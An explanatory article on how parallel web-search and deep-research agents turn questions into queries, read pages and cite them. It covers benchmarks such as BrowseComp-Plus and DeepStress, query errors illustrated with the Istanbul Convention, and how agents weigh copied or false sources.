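# Parallel web-search agents: how they fail and how to test them

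## How a search agent turns a question into an answer

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, open web pages and decide when it has enough information to answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek work this way when they search the web, as do "deep research" products, which spend minutes on a question and return a long report with citations. Many of these systems run several queries, agents or complete attempts in parallel.

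Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, model an agent with three tools, one to search, one to fetch a page and one to stop. The agent uses the same tools whether it is finding a single fact or gathering material for a report. At each step, it chooses which tool to use and what to put into it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, group these choices into three stages (deciding to search, querying and responding), which the eight steps below break down further.

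### One run, step by step

The agent first decides whether to search. A model can answer many questions from what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge). According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and facts about people or companies that might have changed. It answers directly when a request involves established facts, mathematics or creative writing. Developers can influence this choice through their instructions, and OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a setting that makes a search compulsory. Without such a setting, commercial models differ widely in how readily they search.

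Next the agent writes a query, the short string of words that goes to the search engine. In a sample run in Anthropic's documentation, on when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the query is "claude shannon birth date". The search engine receives only those four words and any location or domain filter the developer has set. It doesn't receive the user's wording, the earlier conversation or the agent's reasons for asking, so a condition that the agent leaves out of the query doesn't affect the ranking.

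The search engine returns a ranked list. In the basic design, each entry has a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, the lists averaged about 5 entries per query on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT. The agent does not see lower-ranked pages, pages the search engine has not indexed or pages on blocked domains, and the list does not show what is missing.

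Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured how much evidence a single search can miss. They used 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and they knew which documents held the evidence for each question. When they searched with the full question as the query, the top five results from BM25, a long-established keyword method, contained 1.2% of the evidence documents. The best of the newer methods they tried, which match on meaning, reached 14.5%. These questions are much harder than the ones most people type into a chatbot, but the results show why one search is rarely enough for an agent.

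How much page text arrives with the list depends on the product. In Anthropic's basic version, every result goes into Claude's context window, the text the model can take in at one time. In newer versions Claude can write and run code that filters the results first, so it reads only what its own filter let through. OpenAI caps the context for web search at 128,000 tokens, even for models that could take in more. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

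A snippet may be enough for a date of birth, but for harder questions the agent has to choose which pages to open. Chen and colleagues gave their agents only the first 512 tokens of each of five results. The documents averaged 5,179 words, so this was well under a tenth of a typical document. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer still appeared in the opening of at least one relevant document. When they also let gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question on average.

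According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation from the time of the Claude 4.6 models, Claude can open only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in earlier search results. This security measure also stops the agent from guessing addresses. The page text it receives may come from a stored copy that is older than the live page.

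Software then converts the page to plain text, and the agent reads that text instead of the page a person would see in a browser. The fetch tool could not load sites that build their content with JavaScript, and it cut off text beyond the developer's length limit. *PIXELRAG* (2026) compares seven programs that extract text from Wikipedia, using a language model to grade the output. Even the best scored below 4.4 out of 10 on tables, because running text cannot preserve the alignment of rows, columns and merged cells. *PACE* (2026) notes that in data pipelines for language models generally, the choice of extractor determines which information is kept.

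In some systems, a second model reads the page for the agent, which never sees the text itself. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) used a tool in which a cheaper model reads the page and passes on only what the agent asked for. In one case, the tool failed to get any text out of a PDF on tuition fees at Virginia Tech. The second model made up an answer, and the agent received it as if it had come from the document.

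After each round of reading, the agent decides whether to run another query, open another page or stop. It gets no outside signal that the search is complete. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more, and developers can set a maximum. The number of searches varies widely between models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5 made about 22 searches per question with the better search method, while the open model Qwen3-32B made fewer than one, even though the prompt told it to use the search tool.

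Then the agent writes the answer. It draws on both the retrieved text in its context and its parametric knowledge, and the finished prose doesn't show which source each part came from. Amani and colleagues traced individual claims and found that some rested on cited pages, some on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite, and some on no retrieved page.

The last step adds citations, which link parts of the answer to web addresses. In Anthropic's sample run, the answer gives Shannon's birth as April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation includes the address and title of his Wikipedia page and a quotation, which the tool limits to 150 characters. The quotation includes the date but breaks off without mentioning Petoskey, so a reader has to open the page to check the birthplace. Some systems use a separate agent for this step, including Anthropic's Claude Research,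 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

### Writing the run down

A trace is the recorded sequence of queries, pages, tool results and text that led to an answer. The usual format comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is text the model writes to plan or assess its progress, and it changes nothing in the outside world. An action is a tool call, and an observation is the result it returns. For answering questions and checking facts, the ReAct agent used Wikipedia and had three actions: search for an entity (which returned the first five sentences of its page), look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer.

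Lin and colleagues use a notation that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

X, (R₁, A₁, O₁), (R₂, A₂, O₂), …, (Rₙ, Y)

X is the user's question and the system's instructions. R is a thought (R for reasoning), A is an action, O is an observation, and Y is the final answer after n steps. The Shannon run has n = 2 and consists of a thought about looking up the date, a search, the results, and then the answer.

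The model produces each thought and action from everything before it in the sequence, so a misreading at step 2 is part of the input at step 10. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the trace as a recorded decision process because later parts of a run often reuse an earlier claim as if it were an established fact.

When an agent takes several actions in one step, the single action Aₜ becomes a set, {Aₜ¹, …, Aₜᵐ}, and the observation a matching set, {Oₜ¹, …, Oₜᵐ}. One thought covers all m actions. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question was about a soccer match between 1990 and 1994, with conditions on the referee, yellow cards and substitutions. The agent with one action per step put nearly all of this into a single query and got poor results. With several actions per step, it sent separate, simpler queries, such as "José Roberto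 Wright 1990 World Cup matches referee list" and the equivalent for another referee in 1994. However, the agent writes all m queries before it sees any results, so it can't use what the first query finds to write the second.

A developer's copy of the trace may be incomplete. Anthropic returns the address and title of each search result but encrypts the text, so a developer can see which pages the search returned but not the text that Claude read. OpenAI provides, on request, a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Chatbot companies also generally withhold the model's full reasoning.

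### Three meanings of "parallel"

Fan-out means sending several different queries at the same time within one step, as in the soccer example. A single agent with one context sends them all. It can't use the results of one query to write another in the same step, but all the results enter its context before the next step, so it can compare them.

A second arrangement splits the question among several agents. An agent called the orchestrator plans the work, gives each part of the question to a subagent and writes the final answer. Each subagent works in its own context and reports back. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of Claude Research, in which the orchestrator starts three to five subagents at once and each uses three or more tools in parallel, so fan-out happens inside the subagents. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology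 companies in the S&P 500, which can be divided by company. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task.

The subagents in this design do not read each other's contexts, and the orchestrator sees only their condensed reports, so it misses any detail they leave out. Designers can let agents share more information. *AgentFugue* (2026) tests whether communication between peer agents helps a team avoid redundant work. More communication is not always better, though, since Anthropic's early agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

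An instance is one independent attempt at the question, from first query to final answer, so running five instances means asking the same question five times. The instances share nothing while they work, and any comparison is made after they finish. Their queries can become very different as they search. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports on five independent runs at questions from BrowseComp, a test set described below. The average similarity of the runs' queries, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third.

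The three arrangements have different effects on speed and cost, and a system can combine all of them.

### The test sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can be compared on the same test. An LLM judge is a language model that scores results by comparing an answer with the correct one or checking a claim against its source.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are short, hard to find on the web and easy to check. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote the questions. Each writer started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fit. The writer then confirmed that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the leading models of the time could not solve the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder. The questions cover entertainment,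 science, history, politics and geography, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

BrowseComp runs on the live web, which keeps changing, and a low score on it does not show whether the search engine or the agent was at fault. BrowseComp-Plus addresses both problems by using 830 of the same questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Fourteen student annotators spent over 400 hours checking which documents support each answer. On average, a question has about 6 evidence documents and 76 "hard negatives", which are pages that turned up in related searches and can mislead an agent. This allowed Chen and colleagues to test how well a model finds documents separately from how well it uses them. For gpt-4.1, nearly all of the difficulty was in the search. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents, but only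 14.6% when it had to find them through BM25.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests long reports with 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, written by experienced specialists in 22 fields. The mix of fields matches that of about 44,000 real requests from users of a search chatbot. The tasks have no single right answer, so an LLM judge scores each report against a reference report for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions. A score of 50 means the judge rated the two reports equally. A separate procedure opens the cited pages and has a judge decide whether they support the statements attached to them.

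### Where each step goes wrong

Most scores on these benchmarks depend only on the final answer, which can be correct even when the run was faulty. Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 traces from three 2025 models and had experts mark the harmful errors. At least one such error appeared in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. The agents searched often, with a fairly low error rate, but the rates were much higher for making decisions and finalizing the answer.

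Yu and colleagues sorted search agents' errors by the stage where they arise, and most of the errors in the table come from their list.

| Step | Typical error | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | Answering from memory when the facts have changed | A trace with no search in it |
| Write queries | Vague or repeated queries, or a missing condition | The query strings, next to the question |
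| Receive titles and snippets | Ignoring useful evidence already in the results | The full list of results, next to the answer |
| Open pages | Relying on snippets, or hitting a dead or blocked page | The fetch calls and their error codes |
| Extract text | Losing a table or the end of a long page | The extracted text, next to the page in a browser |
| Search again or stop | Stopping too early, or circling around a side issue | The last steps before the answer |
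| Compose the answer | Filling a gap from memory, or passing over a conflict between sources | Each claim, next to the observations |
| Attach citations | Citing a page that does not state the claim | A saved copy of the cited page |

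## Turning the question into search queries

An agent first decides whether to search and what to type. Amani and colleagues studied how commercial chatbots make these decisions by collecting 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The users had requested copies of their own data under EU privacy law and then donated them. ChatGPT accounted for 84% of the conversations.

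People bring different questions to different chatbots, so the team also ran a controlled test. They sent the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations to one model from each company through the company's API. ChatGPT had originally searched the web for 500 of these messages and answered the rest without searching.

### Whether to search

Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. ChatGPT had searched for 500, so the rate varies even among OpenAI's models and products.

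Some of this variation comes from the instructions a company gives its model. Amani and colleagues took published copies of the instructions for three OpenAI models and swapped the parts about web search. o4-mini searched for 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with the stricter ones written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 prompts with its own instructions and only 169 with o4-mini's. The model therefore mattered more than the instructions, and a builder who changes models can't assume that the same instructions will produce the same amount of searching.

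To find out whether the searches helped, the team switched off web access and had each model again answer the prompts for which it had searched. An LLM judge scored both sets of answers from 1 to 5. The last column gives the scores for prompts the model had chosen to answer without searching.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality, search off | Factuality, search on | Factuality, prompts not searched |
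|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 4.36 |

With search on, Claude's answers scored higher for completeness (3.47, against 3.30 without search) but lower for factuality and for relevance (3.72 against 3.85). The other three models improved on all three measures, although Grok's gain in relevance was small enough to be due to chance.

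The rows cover different prompts, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 prompts, and its answers to those were poor without search, so they had a lot of room to improve. Claude searched on most of the 1,000, including many it could already answer fairly well. The judge was also imprecise. On 30 answers that three people also rated, its factuality score was within one point of the human median only 67% of the time. Averaging over 825 prompts reduces random error but not a consistent bias, so the 0.12 drop is weak evidence that searching made Claude's answers less accurate. It is better evidence that searching so often gained Claude little.

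Amani and colleagues also conclude that models are good at recognizing when they don't need to search, because the answers they gave without searching scored highest. But the comparison doesn't include a run where the models had to search for those prompts, so the high scores may only mean that those prompts were easier.

### From a long prompt to a short query

In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typically use two to four words when they search the web themselves. An agent's query is therefore longer than a typical human one, but it leaves out most of what the user wrote.

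Agents draw on the conversation history as well as the user's latest message when they write search queries. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the words in first queries to the history and about 30% to the latest message, with some words in both. Using the history helps when the latest message is "and what about Hungary?", but it can also carry over a condition from an earlier topic. In later rounds, search results supplied many of the new words on Grok but few on ChatGPT or Claude. The models' parametric knowledge supplied a small share, which grew with each round.

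Queries also became more specific from round to round. A judge rated how precisely they named times, places and entities such as people or companies, and all three ratings rose. Narrowing is useful when the added detail is right, but if the agent has guessed a wrong date or name, each further query moves it away from the pages it needs.

The results a query returns depend on the search engine. Claude and Grok received about 9 results per query on average, more than DeepSeek but fewer than ChatGPT. Grok ran 4.6 queries per prompt and Claude ran 1.8, so Grok collected just over 40 results per prompt and Claude about 17. ChatGPT also collected just over 40, and DeepSeek collected about 14.

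The engines also favor different websites. In the conversations, ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. When the team used the APIs, the shares were 48% and 29%. Reddit and YouTube ranked high for ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent only on DeepSeek. Claude's most common domains included GitHub, Stack Overflow and Microsoft's developer documentation. The paper's main text reports no Reddit or YouTube pages in Claude's results, but its appendix describes both as common on all four platforms.

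Claude's list may partly reflect programmers asking it about code, but the engines still favored different domains when all the models received the same prompts. The same query can lead to different evidence on two platforms, so a builder who switches search engines should repeat any retrieval tests.

### What a keyword query leaves out

A user might ask, "Which EU member states have not ratified the Istanbul Convention?" The convention is a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. In mid-November 2026, the answer was Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia.

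Two official sources agree on this. Earlier in 2026, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) named seven member states that had not ratified: these five, plus Armenia and Azerbaijan, which are outside the EU. The European Commission (2026) said in a proposal that 22 of the 27 EU states had ratified, which also leaves five. Hungary may soon ratify. Its prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced on November 12 that his government intends to do so, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Pledges to Ratify European Treaty to Protect Women from Violence* (2026).

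An agent could send the question verbatim. This keeps every condition in the query, but some may not affect the ranking. BM25, the keyword method described earlier, scores a page by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A page's score therefore depends much more on "Istanbul" than on "not", which appears on so many pages that it has almost no weight.

A typical keyword version would be "EU member states ratified Istanbul Convention". Without the "not", the query describes the 22 states that have ratified. It also matches news about states that haven't, such as the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary to Seek Istanbul Convention Ratification in Women's Protection Package* (2026). An agent that skims titles could wrongly conclude from that headline that Hungary has ratified.

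The missing "not" does not always lead to a wrong answer, because the agent still has the user's question in its context. If it finds a full list of the states that have ratified, it can subtract them from the EU's 27 members. It can't do this from scattered articles about single countries. Negation is also easier to lose when a second model reads the pages and is given only the query, not the user's question.

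An imprecise jurisdiction in the query can also mislead the agent. If the agent leaves out "EU", a correct list of seven states looks like the answer. If it keeps "EU" but leaves out "member states", it may find pages about the EU's own accession to the convention, which the European Commission dates to 2023. The EU joined as an organization, which did not count as ratification by any of its members.

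A query can also easily lose the exact relation between the states and the treaty. Signing a treaty signals support for it, while ratifying it makes the state legally bound. All 27 EU members have signed the Istanbul Convention. If an agent replaces "ratified" with "signed" or the vaguer "joined", it may find an accurate page that answers a different question.

The question contains no date, but "have not ratified" means as of now. A query without a year can bring up an old list. For example, a European Women's Lobby article about the European Parliament's vote on EU accession lists six EU states that had yet to ratify, including Latvia. Latvia has since ratified, so the list is out of date.

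Latvia also shows how a query can lead an agent to treat a doubtful premise as fact. Suppose a user asks, "Why did Latvia leave the Istanbul Convention?" Latvia had not left. A parliamentary majority voted to withdraw in the fall of 2025, but the president sent the law back, and the decision passed to the next parliament, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). Because of the vote, the obvious query, "Latvia leaves Istanbul Convention reasons", matches plenty of pages. An agent could accurately quote the reasons for the vote and use them to explain a departure that had not happened. A neutral query, such as "Latvia Istanbul Convention status 2026", makes the agent more likely to notice the problem.

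The agent could also replace the original question with a set of smaller queries:

- "Council of Europe members not ratified Istanbul Convention 2026", to find a list of names
- "number of EU member states ratified Istanbul Convention 2026", to find a count
- "Latvia Istanbul Convention withdrawal status 2026", to check a state that may have left
- "Hungary parliament Istanbul Convention vote November 2026", with similar queries for the other four states, to look for recent changes

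Each query gives one condition more influence on the ranking than it would have in a query with many conditions. The agent can also check the answers against each other, since seven names minus the two outside the EU leaves five, and 27 minus 22 is also five. The agent can send the first three queries at once, but it needs the list of names before it can write the country queries.

### The same question in different words

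A user might ask the same thing in a full sentence, a command or a hurried line with typos. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested whether such differences change what a system does. (Adaptive RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, refers to systems in which the model decides when to look something up.)

The researchers took 500 questions from each of six standard test sets and made six variants of each question: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled, and ungrammatical. Twelve people also rewrote 600 of the questions, producing two new versions of each. The researchers then ran two open models, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a collection of Wikipedia documents. In one of the two setups, Search-o1, the model writes its own queries as it reasons, much as a search agent does.

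The human rewrites kept the meaning, but for up to 55% of questions, depending on the test set, at least one of the two rewrites reversed QwQ-32B's decision on whether to search. Some reversals only waste a search. Skipping a search is more harmful when the model can't answer correctly without one. Jang and colleagues call this error overconfidence, and it happened in up to 9.4% of cases with misspelled questions.

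Accuracy fell as well. On questions that require facts from several documents, QwQ-32B with Search-o1 answered 63.4% correctly in the original wording and 50.6% with spelling errors. Accuracy also fell with a search method that matches on meaning, from 59.2% for the original questions to 45.8% for the misspelled ones and 43.4% for the human rewrites.

A small change in a question's wording can lead the model to search differently. In one example, the original question asked whether the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* was older. A person rewrote it in slightly garbled English, with "Yearst" at the end. The first two queries were almost identical for both versions and found relevant documents. In the third query for the original, the model put the film's title in quotation marks and asked for the director's birth year.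 For the rewrite, the third query was "harvest 3000 years movie director", which found no relevant document. The model then tried "harvest 3000 years korean movie director", which also failed. The model had added "korean" itself, but the film is Ethiopian.

The more the queries for a human rewrite differed from those for the original question, the less often they tended to find the relevant documents (a rank correlation of −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Shorter rewrites tended to produce queries that differed more.

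These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and current agents may handle typos much better. But the larger model was no more stable than the smaller one, despite being more accurate. A high score on neatly written test questions is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle the same questions from real users.

### How queries change during a search

Agents rarely get everything right in the first query, so how they revise it also matters. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym between June and December 2025. DeepResearchGym is a free service for researchers that searches fixed collections of English web pages. The researchers grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions by timing and similarity of topic. Of these sessions, 48% had only one query, and 90%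 of the rest had ten or fewer.

A language model labeled how the query changed in each of about 339,000 sampled pairs of consecutive queries. A second model agreed with 95% of the labels on a subset of 2,000. The collections do not change, so the team could also rerun the queries to see what each one had returned. Result overlap is the number of documents that both queries returned, divided by the number that at least one returned.

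| Change from one query to the next | Share of changes | Result overlap | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another aspect of the topic | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| Nearly repeating the query | 32% | 78% | 21% |
| Narrowing by adding a condition | 22% | 23% | 78% |
| Broadening by dropping a condition | 9% | 23% | 53% |

Agents narrowed their queries more than twice as often as they broadened them, and nearly half of the broader queries were followed immediately by a narrower one. This fits the trend toward specific queries that Amani and colleagues found. It also suggests that agents have trouble recovering after they add a wrong condition, such as "korean", because they need to remove it and removing conditions was their least common move.

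Overall, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier search results, but the agents did not necessarily take them from there. Some may have come from the users' questions, which the logs do not include. Ning and colleagues also count a word as new if it was missing from the previous query, so if an agent drops "EU" from one query and restores it in the next, "EU" counts as new, and it probably appears in the earlier results too. On the other hand, the measure misses ideas that an agent took from the results and reworded. Amani and colleagues could compare ChatGPT's and Claude's queries with the conversation, and they traced far more of the new words to the conversation than to search results.

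Agents changed the number of results they requested per query in only 1.35% of sessions, and in about 92% of sessions they requested 1, 5 or 10. If a sound query ranks the right page twelfth, requesting 20 results would find it, but most of these agents could apparently only reword the query.

The logs do not record whether any session ended in a correct answer, which model was searching or what instructions it had, so they can show how common a search habit is but not whether it leads to correct answers.

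### Checks a builder can run

The simplest check is to list the conditions in the question and mark whether each one appears in at least one query in the trace. For the Istanbul Convention question, the conditions are the treaty, the relation (ratified), the negation, the group (EU member states) and the time (now). The keyword query above includes the treaty, the relation and the group but omits the negation and the time. The builder should also look for conditions that appear in a query but not in the question or in any page the agent has read.

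A condition missing from the query is a warning, since the agent may still apply it while reading, and an added condition may be a reasonable guess. The builder must also check the answer before calling either an error. An LLM judge can review many traces first, but the builder should still check a sample by hand. On the related task of rating how specific a query is, Amani and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time.

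Another check is to change the wording and compare the results. *RE-Searcher* (2025) does this for single queries by replacing a word with a synonym, adding a word or deleting one, then measuring how similar the new search results are to the old ones. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) does it for whole answers, comparing the domains that AI search products cite for a question with those they cite for seven variants, one of which is reduced to keywords. Agents also vary without any rewording, as the independent runs in *Explore Before Committing* did, so the builder should run the unchanged question several times and attribute only the variation beyond that baseline to the wording.

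Neither check shows whether the queries found the right evidence. For that, the builder needs questions for which at least one relevant page is already known. If G is the set of known relevant pages and D is the set of all pages that the agent's queries returned, then

recall = |G ∩ D| / |G|

Recall for the whole run is the share of the known pages that the agent had a chance to read. Jang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of searches that returned no relevant page. In the example of the two films, none of the four searches failed in this way with the original wording, but two of the four did with the rewrite. Recall for the whole run could hide this difference if the first two searches had already found most of the pages.

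BrowseComp-Plus comes with its evidence documents already marked. On the live web, the builder has to choose the pages, save the results of each run and accept any page that contains the same facts. For the Istanbul Convention question, G could include PACE's list of seven states and the European Commission's count of 22, along with copies on other sites.

When a known page is missing from the results, the builder can search for its exact title. If the page appears, the engine has indexed it and the agent's queries were the problem. If it doesn't, the engine may not have indexed the page or may be blocking its domain, and rewriting the queries is unlikely to help.

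## Judging the pages that come back

*DeepStress* by Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tests how search agents handle bad pages. Its examples include two pages that a search on how the composer Claude Debussy changed orchestral music might return. One is accurate but starts, "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game". The other, a sober paragraph on a reputable-looking site, falsely describes him as a Baroque composer of the 17th century.

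An agent has to judge four separate properties of a page. A page is relevant if it addresses the query. It appears trustworthy if its address, layout and style resemble those of a credible source. It is accurate if its claims are true. It is independent if its information has a different origin from that on the other pages found.

The agent can judge a page's relevance and apparent trustworthiness from the page alone. It needs other evidence to judge accuracy, and at least two pages to judge whether sources are independent. A page can also stop being accurate, as the European Women's Lobby list did when Latvia ratified the Istanbul Convention.

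### Ten pages, one source

Suppose a company announces in a press release that its battery lasts twenty years, and ten news sites rewrite the release without testing the battery. An agent that searches for the battery finds ten pages that agree, but it has only one source because they all rely on the company's claim.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let L be how many times likelier a report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, and let k be the number of independent origins. Then

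odds after reading = odds before reading × Lᵏ

If L is 4 and the odds start even, one report raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Ten independent reports would raise them to more than a million to one. Ten copies of one press release leave them at 4 to 1, because the news sites would have copied the release whether or not it was true. Many real cases fall in between. A reporter who reprints the release but also calls an outside engineer adds some new evidence.

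Language models often count copies as extra evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on claims from news reports, including lies about invented people that the models could not check against memory. Two locally run models accepted far more of these lies when given three reports from three outlets instead of one report, although acceptance did not rise steadily after that. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no difference to these two models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. Gemini Flash accepted a single report 93% of the time, so copies could add little.

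The researchers wrote the notes themselves. An agent on the web has to work out which pages share an origin, and this experiment did not test whether models can do that.

Copied pages are harder to judge when they have been reworded. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that paraphrased repetition can persuade models more than distinct supporting documents do. News sites often rewrite press releases, so agents will find many reworded copies.

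The same problem arises in medicine, where several journal articles may report on one clinical trial. A model may identify the articles as reports of the same trial and still give them too much weight. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of a study while keeping the useful information from each. An agent could likewise count the battery articles as one source but keep the engineer's comment.

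Sometimes one source is enough. The two official counts for the Istanbul Convention may not be independent, since both probably come from the Council of Europe's own treaty records. But those records are the best available evidence of who has ratified, and even many news articles would add little to them.

### How agents react to bad pages

In DeepStress, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a simulator. Each time an agent sends a query, the simulator uses an open model, Gemma-4-31B, to write one short document in response. The researchers set how likely each document is to be relevant, to look trustworthy and to be accurate, and the simulator draws each property separately.

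Gemma writes accurate documents from evidence supplied with the test question. For false documents, it is instructed to introduce severe errors. Irrelevant documents are about a different question. Gemma writes untrustworthy documents as clickbait, and each carries the address of a site from a public list of misleading and fake websites. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgments matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for accuracy.

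The researchers tested 12 systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, an older test set whose questions combine a few facts from Wikipedia. In one scenario all the documents were good. In the other six, one of three properties dropped to 50% or 0% while the other two stayed at 100%. This produced 33,600 traces (12 systems × 400 questions × 7 scenarios). Six of the systems were OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other six used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every system could search up to 100 times per question.

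Several of the open agents barely reacted to obvious signs that a site was unreliable. Search-R1 answered 78–80% of questions correctly at every level of trustworthiness and did not clearly abstain more often when the documents looked untrustworthy. The GPT systems were more cautious. When every document looked untrustworthy, gpt-5-mini at low effort abstained in 22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it searched until its budget ran out in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%.

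However, the documents that looked untrustworthy in these scenarios were meant to be accurate, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring the warning signs. Ignoring them would do harm on sites that look unreliable and also publish false claims, but the researchers did not test that combination.

Irrelevant documents had a much larger effect, sharply reducing the share of correct answers for all systems. Search-R1 gave a wrong answer in 79.2% of runs when every document was irrelevant, compared with 19.5% when all were good. GPT systems mostly avoided wrong answers because they abstained at low effort or ran out of budget at high effort.

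False documents on the right topic misled some agents even more than irrelevant ones did. SpiqaDR, an agent the researchers trained, abstained in 38.0% of runs when every document was irrelevant but in only 15.2% when every document was false. DR-Tulu gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones. A likely reason is that a false text about Debussy looks like an answer to a question about him, whereas a text about the siege of Sparta is obviously irrelevant.

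The agents' reasoning fits this explanation. When all documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR noted the irrelevance in nearly 80% of sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all on HotpotQA, but it rarely mentioned doubts about trustworthiness or accuracy. Search-R1 almost never commented on relevance, trustworthiness or accuracy. Across systems, though, mentioning such doubts did not clearly lead to better answers.

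### Giving credit for caution

Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. Rousseau and colleagues wanted a score that rewards an agent for holding back when its evidence is poor, so they defined the Reliability-Aware Score (RAS). It starts from the reliability of the documents:

ρ = T × R × F

T is the share of documents that looked trustworthy, R is the share that were relevant, and F is the share that were factually accurate. A correct answer scores 1. An abstention, or a run that exhausts its search budget, scores 1 − ρ. A wrong answer, or a run that ends without a properly marked answer, scores 0.

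Suppose an agent is asked ten questions and given documents that are all relevant and look trustworthy, but only half of them are accurate. Then ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and each abstention earns half a point. If the agent answers five questions correctly, abstains on three and gets two wrong, its RAS is (5 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. An agent with five correct and five wrong answers would have the same accuracy but an RAS of 0.5.

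The table compares some of the systems. "Bad documents" is the average of the three scenarios in which one property was at 0%.

| System | Correct, good documents | Correct, bad documents | RAS, bad documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, high effort | 63% | 27% | 0.96 |
| gpt-5-mini, low effort | 71% | 41% | 0.90 |
| gpt-5-nano, medium effort | 83% | 41% | 0.84 |
| SpiqaDR | 61% | 24% | 0.48 |
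| Search-R1 | 80% | 35% | 0.37 |
| AutoRefine | 67% | 28% | 0.28 |

RAS separates gpt-5-mini from Search-R1, even though their accuracy with bad documents is fairly close. But gpt-5-mini at high effort got its 0.96 largely by failing to answer, and it also ran out of budget in about a third of runs when the documents were good. An agent that always abstained would score 1 with bad documents and 0 with good ones, so RAS is useful only when a builder reports it for both.

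The score also gives the same credit to an agent that says it doesn't know after two searches as to one that makes 100 searches and never answers. The researchers chose this for simplicity and suggest that a builder could give the second agent less credit. Another debatable choice is to give full credit for abstaining when every document looks untrustworthy but is accurate. The researchers argue that an agent shouldn't have to rely on a source that looks unreliable.

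### Correct answers from false pages

When every document was false, every system still answered at least 10% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and gpt-5-mini at medium effort answered 60% correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy dropped almost to zero.

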